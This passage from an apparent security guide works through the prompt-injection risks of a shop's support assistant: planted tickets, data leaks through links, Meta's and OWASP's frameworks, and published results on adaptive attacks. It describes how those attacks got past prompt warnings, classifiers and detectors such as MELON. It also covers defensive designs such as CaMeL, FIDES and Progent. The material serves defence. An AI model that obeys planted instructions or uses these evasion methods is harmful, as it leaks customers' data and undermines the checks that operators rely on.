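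Meta illustrates the choice with an assistant that manages someone's inbox. The developers could let it read email only from trusted senders, so that hostile text never reaches it. They could run it in a test environment with no real data. Or they could let it read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The shop has fewer options, because a public support assistant has to read what the public writes. The shop could remove the assistant's access to orders, leaving a bot that answers general questions about returns. It could keep the access and have staff approve each refund and email, which would take 100 hours a month for the refunds alone, on the earlier estimate. Or it could restrict the assistant's actions in code so tightly that an attacker could do little with them through hostile text.

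Meta evidently accepts restrictions of this kind. One of its examples is a travel assistant that searches the web, holds the user's private information and makes bookings. Meta counts it as lacking the ability to act, because the user confirms every booking and the assistant can't visit web addresses it made up. An agent's compliance therefore depends on how well its restrictions work, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

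Limiting an agent to two properties also doesn't prevent every harm. The rule appears to permit an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things but holds no private data, and the kettle refunds show why that could be a mistake. Whether the rule does permit it depends on what counts as "sensitive systems". If the payment system counts, the refund tool gives the agent two of the properties, the tickets give it the third, and the agent needs supervision. Meta's own example of an agent without sensitive access is a research assistant whose browser runs in a restrictive sandbox (an isolated environment) with no saved logins. This suggests a broad reading of the term that includes the payment system, and the shop should adopt that reading.

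An agent that reads untrusted text and private data but cannot act can still mislead people. A planted ticket could make the assistant give customers a false support number that the attacker answers. An agent can also delete the wrong record by mistake, even if it reads only trusted text. Meta says the rule does not cover misinformation or agent mistakes, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege (giving each component only the access its current task needs).

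The rule applies only within a single session, so it can also fail to stop an attack that spans two. If one session reads a hostile message and saves a summary of it, a later session may treat the summary as the shop's own text and act on it with full access, even though each session obeys the rule on its own. The team can prevent this by treating anything written under the influence of untrusted text as untrusted, however many times the system has stored or summarised it.

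The same caution applies when an agent's access changes while it is running. Meta says an agent may start by browsing the web without private data and then open internal systems, provided it gives up external communication. That change must be permanent because the web text is still in the agent's context.

### What each capability adds

Both shortcuts concern prompt injection, so a team also needs a way to notice other kinds of failure. Two OWASP lists can serve as checklists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, updated in August 2026, treats the model as a component of an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December with help from more than 100 experts, treats the model as an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and causes effects elsewhere. The shop's assistant falls between the two, and OWASP advises reading both.

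Each row of the table below lists the threats that a type of deployment adds to those in the rows above. The categories overlap, so the placement is approximate.

| Deployment | New capability | Threats it adds | Entries to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Answers a user's messages | Direct injection, leaked instructions, wrong answers, deliberate waste of computing, unsafe display of output, a tampered model | LLM list: prompt injection, hidden context exposure, misinformation, unbounded consumption, improper output handling, supply chain |
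| RAG | Reads stored documents | Indirect injection, false passages, other people's documents in the results | LLM list: sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Tool use | Reads live records and changes them | Unwanted actions, overly broad access, data sent out through tools, compromised tools | LLM list: excessive agency. Agentic list: tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
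| Agent | Plans, repeats and remembers | A changed goal pursued over many steps, planted memories, errors that spread | Agentic list: agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, cascading failures |

Some of the agentic entries resemble older ones. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agent goal hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. This usually begins with prompt injection, but an agent that accepts a false instruction may pursue the new goal through twenty tool calls, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. Tool misuse includes calls that the agent has permission to make. Fidelis Security gives the example of an agent deleting records when its job was only to read them.

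Respan recommends naming the feature that makes each entry possible. If an entry has no matching feature, either it doesn't apply or the team has overlooked something. Two agentic entries in the full list that Giskard (2025) reproduces don't apply to the shop. Its assistant runs no code, which rules out unexpected code execution, and works with no other agents, which rules out insecure communication between agents. The team should also write down which edition it used, because "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 list and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one.

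For the shop, the most useful entry is vector and embedding weaknesses, which covers the numerical search that selects passages. Respan notes that many failures of this kind need no planted instructions. The team had listed past tickets as a source but forgotten that they are also data. The tickets contain other customers' names, addresses and complaints, so an honest question about a kettle could retrieve a stranger's address, and the assistant could repeat it. Adding the tickets to the list of data raises the number of possible paths from 44 to 56.

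Exposure of the hidden context is a smaller risk. A customer who learns that the assistant asks for a photograph only for claims above £50 may start claiming £49. Invicti reports that OWASP treats such exposure mainly as an aid to other attacks, because it shows an attacker the system's rules and tools.

### The shop's paths in order

The team can now rank the paths by how much harm each could do and how easily someone could start it. Putting permanent harm to other people first and then sorting by ease of access is more useful than the common method of multiplying two scores out of five, which can hide important differences. Refund fraud might score 2 for harm and 5 for ease, and a tampered model 5 for harm and 2 for ease. Both come to 10, although they require different work.

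| Path | Who can start it | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes another customer's number, and the order service returns that person's orders | Any logged-in customer | Potentially every customer's orders, permanently | Cut before launch |
| Planted text sends a customer's details to an outside address by email, link or picture | Anyone who can open a ticket | One customer's details per success, permanently | Cut before launch |
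| The search finds an old ticket, and the reply repeats a stranger's details | Any customer, even by accident | Some personal details, permanently | Cut before launch |
| A planted ticket makes the assistant give out a false support number | Anyone who can open a ticket | Fraud against customers, out of the shop's sight | Guard for as long as the assistant reads tickets |
| A false story, altered photograph or planted ticket produces an undeserved refund | Any customer | Money, up to the refund ceiling each time | Guard with a rough ceiling |
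| A request sets off a very long loop | Any customer | A larger bill | Guard with a rough step limit |
| A customer extracts the hidden instructions | Any customer | Small, if they contain no secrets | Accept |
| A supplier provides a tampered model or tool | Very few people | Potentially anything | Check suppliers as for other software |

The order look-up comes first, ahead of the planted ticket, because the attacker can see each answer and try again immediately. If the model refuses 99 times out of 100 and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts still give a 95% chance of at least one success. Sequential customer numbers also make the next target easy to guess. An attacker who plants a ticket has to wait for somebody to ask the right question and learns nothing from a refusal.

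The three paths to cut are therefore looking up other people's orders, sending data to addresses that untrusted text can choose, and retrieving strangers' details from old tickets. Launching without the past tickets and the email tool removes the third path and much of the second. The order look-up remains, but the shop can fix it by having its code take the customer number from the login instead of from the model. Links and pictures in replies also remain, and they could still send data to an address chosen by untrusted text, because a customer may paste in something that somebody else wrote.

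The team has to repeat the exercise whenever the lists change, even if the change doesn't seem related to security. For example, if a designer adds product photographs to replies and the chat window loads images from any web address, the assistant has a new way to send data out.

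## How far prompts, filters and model training resist attack

To trace the shop's paths, the team assumed that the model follows every instruction it reads. Real models ignore most planted instructions. Developers can make them ignore more by warning the model in its prompt, screening text with a separate filter, or choosing a model whose maker has trained it to resist. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines hardened developer instructions, a way of marking untrusted text, and a detection product called Prompt Shields.

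### Warnings and markers in the prompt

The simplest defence is a paragraph in the developers' instructions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the paragraph the company supplies with the software that runs its Beam model. It tells the model that tool outputs are data and that only the user's request shows what the user wants. A tool result may supply a value the task needs, such as a file path, but not a new action or recipient.

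Reflection AI tested the warning paragraph on 11 models in two sets of simulated agent tasks. Each attack planted the same message, written as if it came from the user, asking the agent to do something else first. In the first set, Inkling 1T carried out the attacker's goal in 43.4% of runs without the warning and 1.1% with it. The rate fell from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam. The warning had little effect on ordinary work, with changes in task completion ranging from a drop of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 2.

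That is a large gain for one paragraph, but the warning also covers rules in the shop's help pages. The model gets the rule about photographs for refunds above £50 from a retrieved help page, so it should ignore that rule if it takes the warning literally. The developers would have to move such rules from the help pages into their own instructions.

Other prompt defences change the layout of the context. Spotlighting puts special markers around passages to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are based on the assumption that planted text works by distracting the model from the user's request.

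### Classifiers on input and output

A classifier here is a second, usually much smaller model that scores how closely a piece of text resembles an attack. Its developers train it on harmless text and known attacks. The application passes each message, document or tool result through the classifier and withholds anything that scores above a chosen threshold. An output classifier checks the main model's replies or tool calls before the application acts on them.

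Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, such as a customer writing "ignore my last message, I meant the blue kettle". When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's classifier catches 90% of the conversations that retrieve the planted ticket and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a month it would flag 27 of the 30 affected conversations and about 300 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be real.

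Some detectors test how a model behaves when given the text instead of scoring the text itself. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed what the model is doing. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to the tool results rather than the user.

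### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Role tags affect a model's behaviour only if it has been trained to respond to them. Model makers do this with examples in which two sources conflict. For instance, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to do something else. Training rewards summarising the email and penalises obeying the instruction inside it. After many such examples, the model tends to put the developers' instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last, an order called the instruction hierarchy. Two research systems, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train models in a similar way specifically to resist injection.

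This training produces a tendency that varies considerably between models. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which standard attacks had success scores of 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini, an older model trained this way. Many newer models do far better against a familiar attack. In Reflection AI's tests, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the planted message in at most 0.2% of runs when the prompt contained no warning.

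### Attackers who know the defence

All of these are static tests, meaning the researchers chose the attacks beforehand. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and keeps adjusting the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

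Every attack ran the same loop: propose a text, score how close it came to the goal, keep the best candidates and revise them. The four families of attack differed mainly in how they produced the next candidate:

- Gradient attacks used the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks trained an attacking model by rewarding the texts that came closest.
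- Search attacks had an LLM rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which they could watch the agent's tool calls as it responded to their text.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the papers that proposed those defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both on most of the models tested.

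The table shows results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do simulated office work.

| Defence | Static attacks that succeeded | Cases the search broke within 800 tries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
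| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work, but it stopped very few attacks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, though the agent completed only 39% of its tasks when using it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as protective if developers tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

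One attack on prompt sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the user's task doesn't help against this, because the malicious action appears to serve it. The texts that passed the classifiers often read like routine company notices, and a classifier that flagged them would also flag real notices. The email in the EchoLeak attack also got past a Microsoft classifier. Against MELON, the search found instructions that applied only when the task was something other than a summary, so the harmful call never appeared in MELON's second run. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the task while leaving the secret key intact.

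Training failed, and most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated instructions from the system's developers, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, and the success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Both had been trained on attacks generated in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same approach failed for image classifiers, where training gave real protection only when it included attacks optimised against the model as it learned.

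GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than the other models did. The search broke it in 75% of cases with no added defence and in 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that more tries would close the gap, and they may be right, since people did better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

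The attackers in the study had advantages, such as a search that could see the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider who plants a ticket at the shop could not see. The study was designed to test whether the defences can be broken at all, and it gives only a rough idea of how much effort that takes. But the shop's attacker also gets some feedback, because someone who has planted a ticket about kettles can log in as a customer, ask about a kettle and see what the assistant does.

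### The Gray Swan competition

Another contest, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes, measured how often individual attempts succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write text in one place, such as an email, a file or a web page. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The planted kettle ticket would have met both conditions.

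Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, like the shop's, compared with 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

These figures are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from Nasr and colleagues. The competition reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, while Nasr and colleagues' search reports the share of cases broken at least once in up to 800 tries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two results are fairly consistent. At 8.5% per try, an attacker has an even chance of success by the eighth try, and the search needed a median of 13. Competition participants also broke that model in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

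Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover or guess these details.

The argument is sound about the attacker's knowledge, but other features of the contest lower the success rates. The average includes beginners' failed experiments. Attackers also had only one turn, so they could not adjust to the agent's response within a conversation. Attempts that did harm but left a trace in the reply usually counted as failures. Only about 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the concealment test, which implies that the model carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was about 16%. If the shop's assistant emails a customer's address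 to a stranger, the address is exposed even if the reply mentions the email. The shop should therefore treat 0.5% as the success rate of a well-informed attacker of average skill who must also stay hidden.

Attackers can also reuse each other's attacks. Forty-four attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time when replayed on the other models. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

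### Figures from the model makers

Model makers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's are unusually useful because they often state the number of attempts. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but attacks succeeded far more often when it operated a graphical interface.

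Newer models aren't always harder to fool. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, according to *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, a blog post about the Opus 4.8 card. Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better than Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Opus 4.5 figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

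| Model | Test | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks by Gray Swan | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 100 | 6.0% |
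| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | 100 | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection test by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The rows can be compared reliably only where the test is the same. For example, the fall from 63.0% to 6.0% at 100 tries may be due as much to a different set of attacks as to a better model.

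According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 22, 2026), Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. If those tests include the 15-try test, Opus 5.5 scores around 2% or less on that one. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser, either. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The test also used Anthropic's own software, so the result includes any protection that software adds. The shop's application would not get that protection by calling the same model.

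Reflection AI's report shows how much the kind of test matters. Beam followed the fixed message in about 3% of runs. Gray Swan then tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 tries per scenario. Individual tries rarely worked, but the attacker could find at least one working injection in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different software for this test, so the result doesn't measure how well Reflection AI's warning paragraph works.

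### What repeated tries add up to

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The planted ticket reaches about 30 conversations a month, or 360 a year. If each conversation is an independent try that succeeds 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the competition, there is an 84% chance that the model leaks a customer's details at least once within the year.

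Independence is a strong assumption, and it fits the Opus 4.5 figures reasonably well for ten tries but badly for a hundred. Starting from 4.7% for one try, the formula predicts 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The graphical-interface results for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. At 17.8% for one try, the formula predicts near certainty long before the 200th try, but the reported rate was 78.6%.

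The most likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks on Opus 4.5 have a 7.5% chance of success per try in 63% of the test cases and never succeed in the other 37%, the expected success rates after one, ten and a hundred tries are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the reported figures. Three numbers can't prove such a simple model, and some of the cases it treats as immune might fail on the thousandth try. But the competition results also suggest that vulnerability varies by scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 each. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 30 should have been broken at least once, but only 13 were. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the difference.

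This changes what the 84% means for the shop. If only 13 of 37 situations are vulnerable, with a correspondingly higher rate in each, the average chance of a leak over 360 tries is about 35%. That average doesn't describe the shop's own risk, because its assistant is either in a vulnerable situation, where a leak within the year is almost certain, or in one that resists the attack. The team can't tell which from a published rate.

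A planted ticket also differs from a contest entry in that its text stays the same. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. A ticket with wording that works would therefore probably cause a leak within the first few conversations that retrieve it, while one that fails might keep failing all year. How many different texts an attacker can test matters more than how often the search retrieves one of them. If the shop uses a publicly available model, the attacker can do much of that testing without touching the shop's systems.

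### What the shop gets for its effort

A warning paragraph takes an afternoon to write, and the shop has to choose a model anyway. Suppose these two measures cut the chance that the assistant follows the planted ticket from one in fifty to one in two hundred. If we treat the conversations as independent, which is more plausible for 30 tries than for 360, the chance of a leak in a month falls from 45% to about 14%. That reduction is worth the small amount of work, but 14% a month is still far too high for the shop to rely on these measures alone. PYMNTS similarly says that a 1% success rate under adaptive attack "represents meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

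A classifier that blocks whatever it flags is harder to justify. At the rates assumed above, it would interrupt the conversations of about 300 honest customers a month. The shop could have the classifier raise alarms instead of blocking. One true alarm is enough to lead staff to the planted ticket, and once they delete it, no later conversation can retrieve it. Checking 327 alarms at two minutes each would take staff about 11 hours a month.

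The shop could also use alarms to limit the number of tries, by suspending the assistant for any account that triggers several in a day. Someone attacking through the chat window has to send many messages, and against a model like Opus 4.5, an attacker who gets ten tries instead of a hundred succeeds about half as often. The limit won't stop a skilled attacker who has learned to write messages that the classifier doesn't flag. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web were of this kind.

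## Designs that limit the harm when the model is deceived

Warnings, classifiers and better training make the assistant less likely to obey the planted ticket. The shop can also build its software so that obeying the ticket does little harm. In such a system, the model proposes actions and ordinary code allows or blocks them, so a deceived model can't exceed the permissions that the code enforces.

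Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can meet this standard, so they look for narrower agents that can meet it and still do useful work.

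### Why the decision belongs outside the model

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a short proof that no check inside the model can guarantee the right decision about an action when that decision depends on who wrote the text. Suppose two conversations contain exactly the same text, but an employee wrote a certain passage in one and a stranger wrote it in the other. A shop wants to allow the resulting action in the first case and refuse it in the second. A deterministic check whose only input is the text must treat both cases alike, so it either allows the stranger's action or blocks the employee's. Only the shop's records show who wrote the passage.

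The code that makes such decisions is a reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues use the report's three requirements as a checklist for agents: the monitor must check every action, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify.

The shop could fail each of these requirements. If its checkpoint covers refunds and emails, but the chat window loads images from any address the model writes, data can leave in those addresses unchecked. If the assistant can edit the file that stores the rules, it can rewrite them when deceived. If the monitor is a second LLM that judges each call, an attacker can try to deceive it too, and nobody can verify what it will allow, whereas an engineer can read a page of rules covering four tools in full.

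### Labels that follow the data

A monitor that receives only a request to email a certain address can't determine whether the address came from the customer's account or from a ticket. Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels to it and updating them as the system combines data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret.

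Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe finer labels that list people. One list contains everybody who could have written the data, and the other contains everybody who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the list of possible writers grows and the list of permitted readers shrinks. Suppose the model writes a reply using customer C-1841's order and an old ticket from customer C-0977. Staff may read both, but each customer may read only their own, so the permitted readers of the reply are

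$$\{\text{C-1841},\ \text{staff}\} \cap \{\text{C-0977},\ \text{staff}\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

The monitor would refuse to show this reply to C-1841. That keeps an old ticket from revealing a stranger's address, but it also blocks a reply that contains nothing private from the ticket.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if all the data that influenced it is trusted, and data may be sent to a recipient only if that recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule alone would limit leaks but still let a planted ticket trigger refunds.

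These rules soon stop an ordinary agent from working. Once the assistant reads a single ticket, its whole context counts as untrusted, and so does every tool call it writes afterwards. A useful agent therefore has to separate reading untrusted text from choosing actions.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to arrange that separation, and each gives up some flexibility.

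In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. The shop's assistant might offer to show the last order, start a return or open the password page. A planted ticket can't deceive the model because the model never reads it. But the assistant also can't explain how the returns policy applies to a cracked lid or help with a request that the developers didn't foresee.

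A plan-then-execute agent writes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data, and code then carries out the list. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, the list has one call to read the calendar and another to email a fixed address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

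It also matters when such an agent gives up its tools. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used machine-checked proofs to compare agents with otherwise identical ones whose model never obeys untrusted text. If the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call, then injections that make a single call cause no extra leaks through the messages an attacker receives. If the agent instead reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then gives up its email tool, an injected call can run after the agent has read the secret but before it loses the tool. Early withdrawal also prevents the agent from sending a legitimate reply afterwards.

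Map-reduce suits large sets of documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no, and code combines the answers. If the shop counts how many of 500 tickets mention cracked lids, a planted ticket can falsify only its own answer and change the total by one. The pattern doesn't work for questions that require reading several documents together.

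Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output in a variable such as `$ADDRESS`, and the privileged model can pass the variable's name to a tool without receiving its value. Hostile text can therefore corrupt a value but can't determine the next action. The drawbacks are that the privileged model can't use the untrusted material when planning, and developers have to rebuild the application around the split.

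In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program, including conditions and calls to quarantined models. The program can handle more complicated jobs than a fixed list of steps, and other software can follow each value through it. However, the model must write code in advance for situations that an ordinary agent would handle as they came up. Hostile text can also still change the content of an email the program was already going to send.

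Context minimization limits how much a hostile user's message can influence the model's answer. For example, an application can turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message before the model writes an answer from the results. If the customer argued for a discount, that argument can't influence the wording of the quote. However, the answer also can't address any details that the query left out, and the pattern doesn't protect against instructions in the query results.

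Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimization patterns for a furniture retailer's support chatbot, one of the paper's case studies. They rate the risk from retrieved documents as low because they assume the company wrote them all. Our shop's collection includes past tickets, so it also needs a pattern that isolates retrieved text.

### CaMeL, and where the planted ticket stops

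CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with labels. In the words of *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it isolates "control flow from data flow", meaning that it separates the choice of steps from the values that pass between them. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model.
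3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against the developers' policies. In doubtful cases it can ask the user to approve.

For the kettle request, the program might look like this:

```
customer = logged_in_customer()
order    = look_up_order(customer, item="kettle")
passages = search_documents("cracked kettle lid")
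covered  = quarantined("Does our policy cover this?",
                       passages, answer="yes/no")
if covered == "yes":
    issue_refund(order.id, order.amount)
reply    = quarantined("Explain the outcome", passages, order)
show(reply)
```

Suppose the shop has removed personal details from its old tickets and marked them readable by every customer, so the confidentiality rule doesn't block the reply. The search finds the planted ticket, which contains an instruction to email the customer's order details to an outside address.

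The privileged model never reads the ticket because it finished writing the program before the search ran. The quarantined model does read it, and we can assume the ticket deceives it completely, but it has no email tool. When the quarantined model checks whether the policy covers the damage, the interpreter accepts only yes or no, so the model cannot use its answer to request an email. When it drafts a reply, it can write whatever the attacker wants, but the interpreter treats the result as text to display. The shop does not send an email because the program contains no call that sends one.

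If the customer had also asked for a receipt by email, the program would contain a call to send it, with the address taken from the customer's account. A carelessly written program might look for an address in the passages instead, but the tag on that address would show that it came from a ticket, and the policy would block the call.

Two problems remain. The reply could still leak the customer's postcode through an image URL, so the shop has to either treat displaying a reply as an action that the monitor checks or show replies as plain text. The ticket can also set `covered` to yes and cause an undeserved £34 refund. Requiring trusted data for refunds would prevent this, but it would also block honest refunds whenever the search returned a ticket. A better fix is to use only staff-written help pages when deciding on refunds and keep the tickets for troubleshooting advice.

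Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack succeeded using the kind of injection it was designed to stop. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which would raise a £600 model bill to roughly £1,700. If the shop saw the same seven-point gap, staff would have to take over about 2,100 more conversations a month.

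### FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. It shows the model any field that is at least as trusted as the context and replaces the others with variable names. For an email, the model might see the time of arrival but only a variable name in place of the body.

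The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable, but the whole context is then labeled untrusted. Before every tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments.

A FIDES policy can also depend on how much information an answer could carry. Suppose a user wants the agent to read three emails and add a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no to whether one does. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the policy can let the planning model see the answer. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile email could create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the planning model do something else.

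In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced that to 21 by hiding text from the model, and to zero when its policy checks were also turned on.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
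|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four rows, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, and FIDES completed 50%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's errors in using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models may well do better.

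A better model still can't complete tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy exists to prevent. The planning model needs to see the data to choose its next step in about 44% of banking tasks but only 5% of workspace tasks. A company should therefore sort its own tasks by whether the planning model needs to see the data before it relies on anyone else's average.

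### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a rule-based checker between it and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. If a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

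An LLM writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the LLM proposes updates. At the shop, the first rules might allow a refund on any of the customer's orders. After the look-up, the LLM could narrow this to

```
allow issue_refund when order == "88213" and amount <= 34.00
```

A planted ticket might cause the same LLM to add permission to send email. To catch this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, the update needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

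On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had it approve every expansion automatically. The initial rules, without updates, cut it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may loosen the rules through updates, and the solver prevents this only if a person or a setting rejects bad expansions.

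Only 6% of updates were expansions, but with two updates per conversation, the shop's staff would still face 3,600 approvals a month, or 120 hours of work at two minutes each. Refusing all expansions automatically would avoid this work. The shop also has few enough tools to write its rules by hand.

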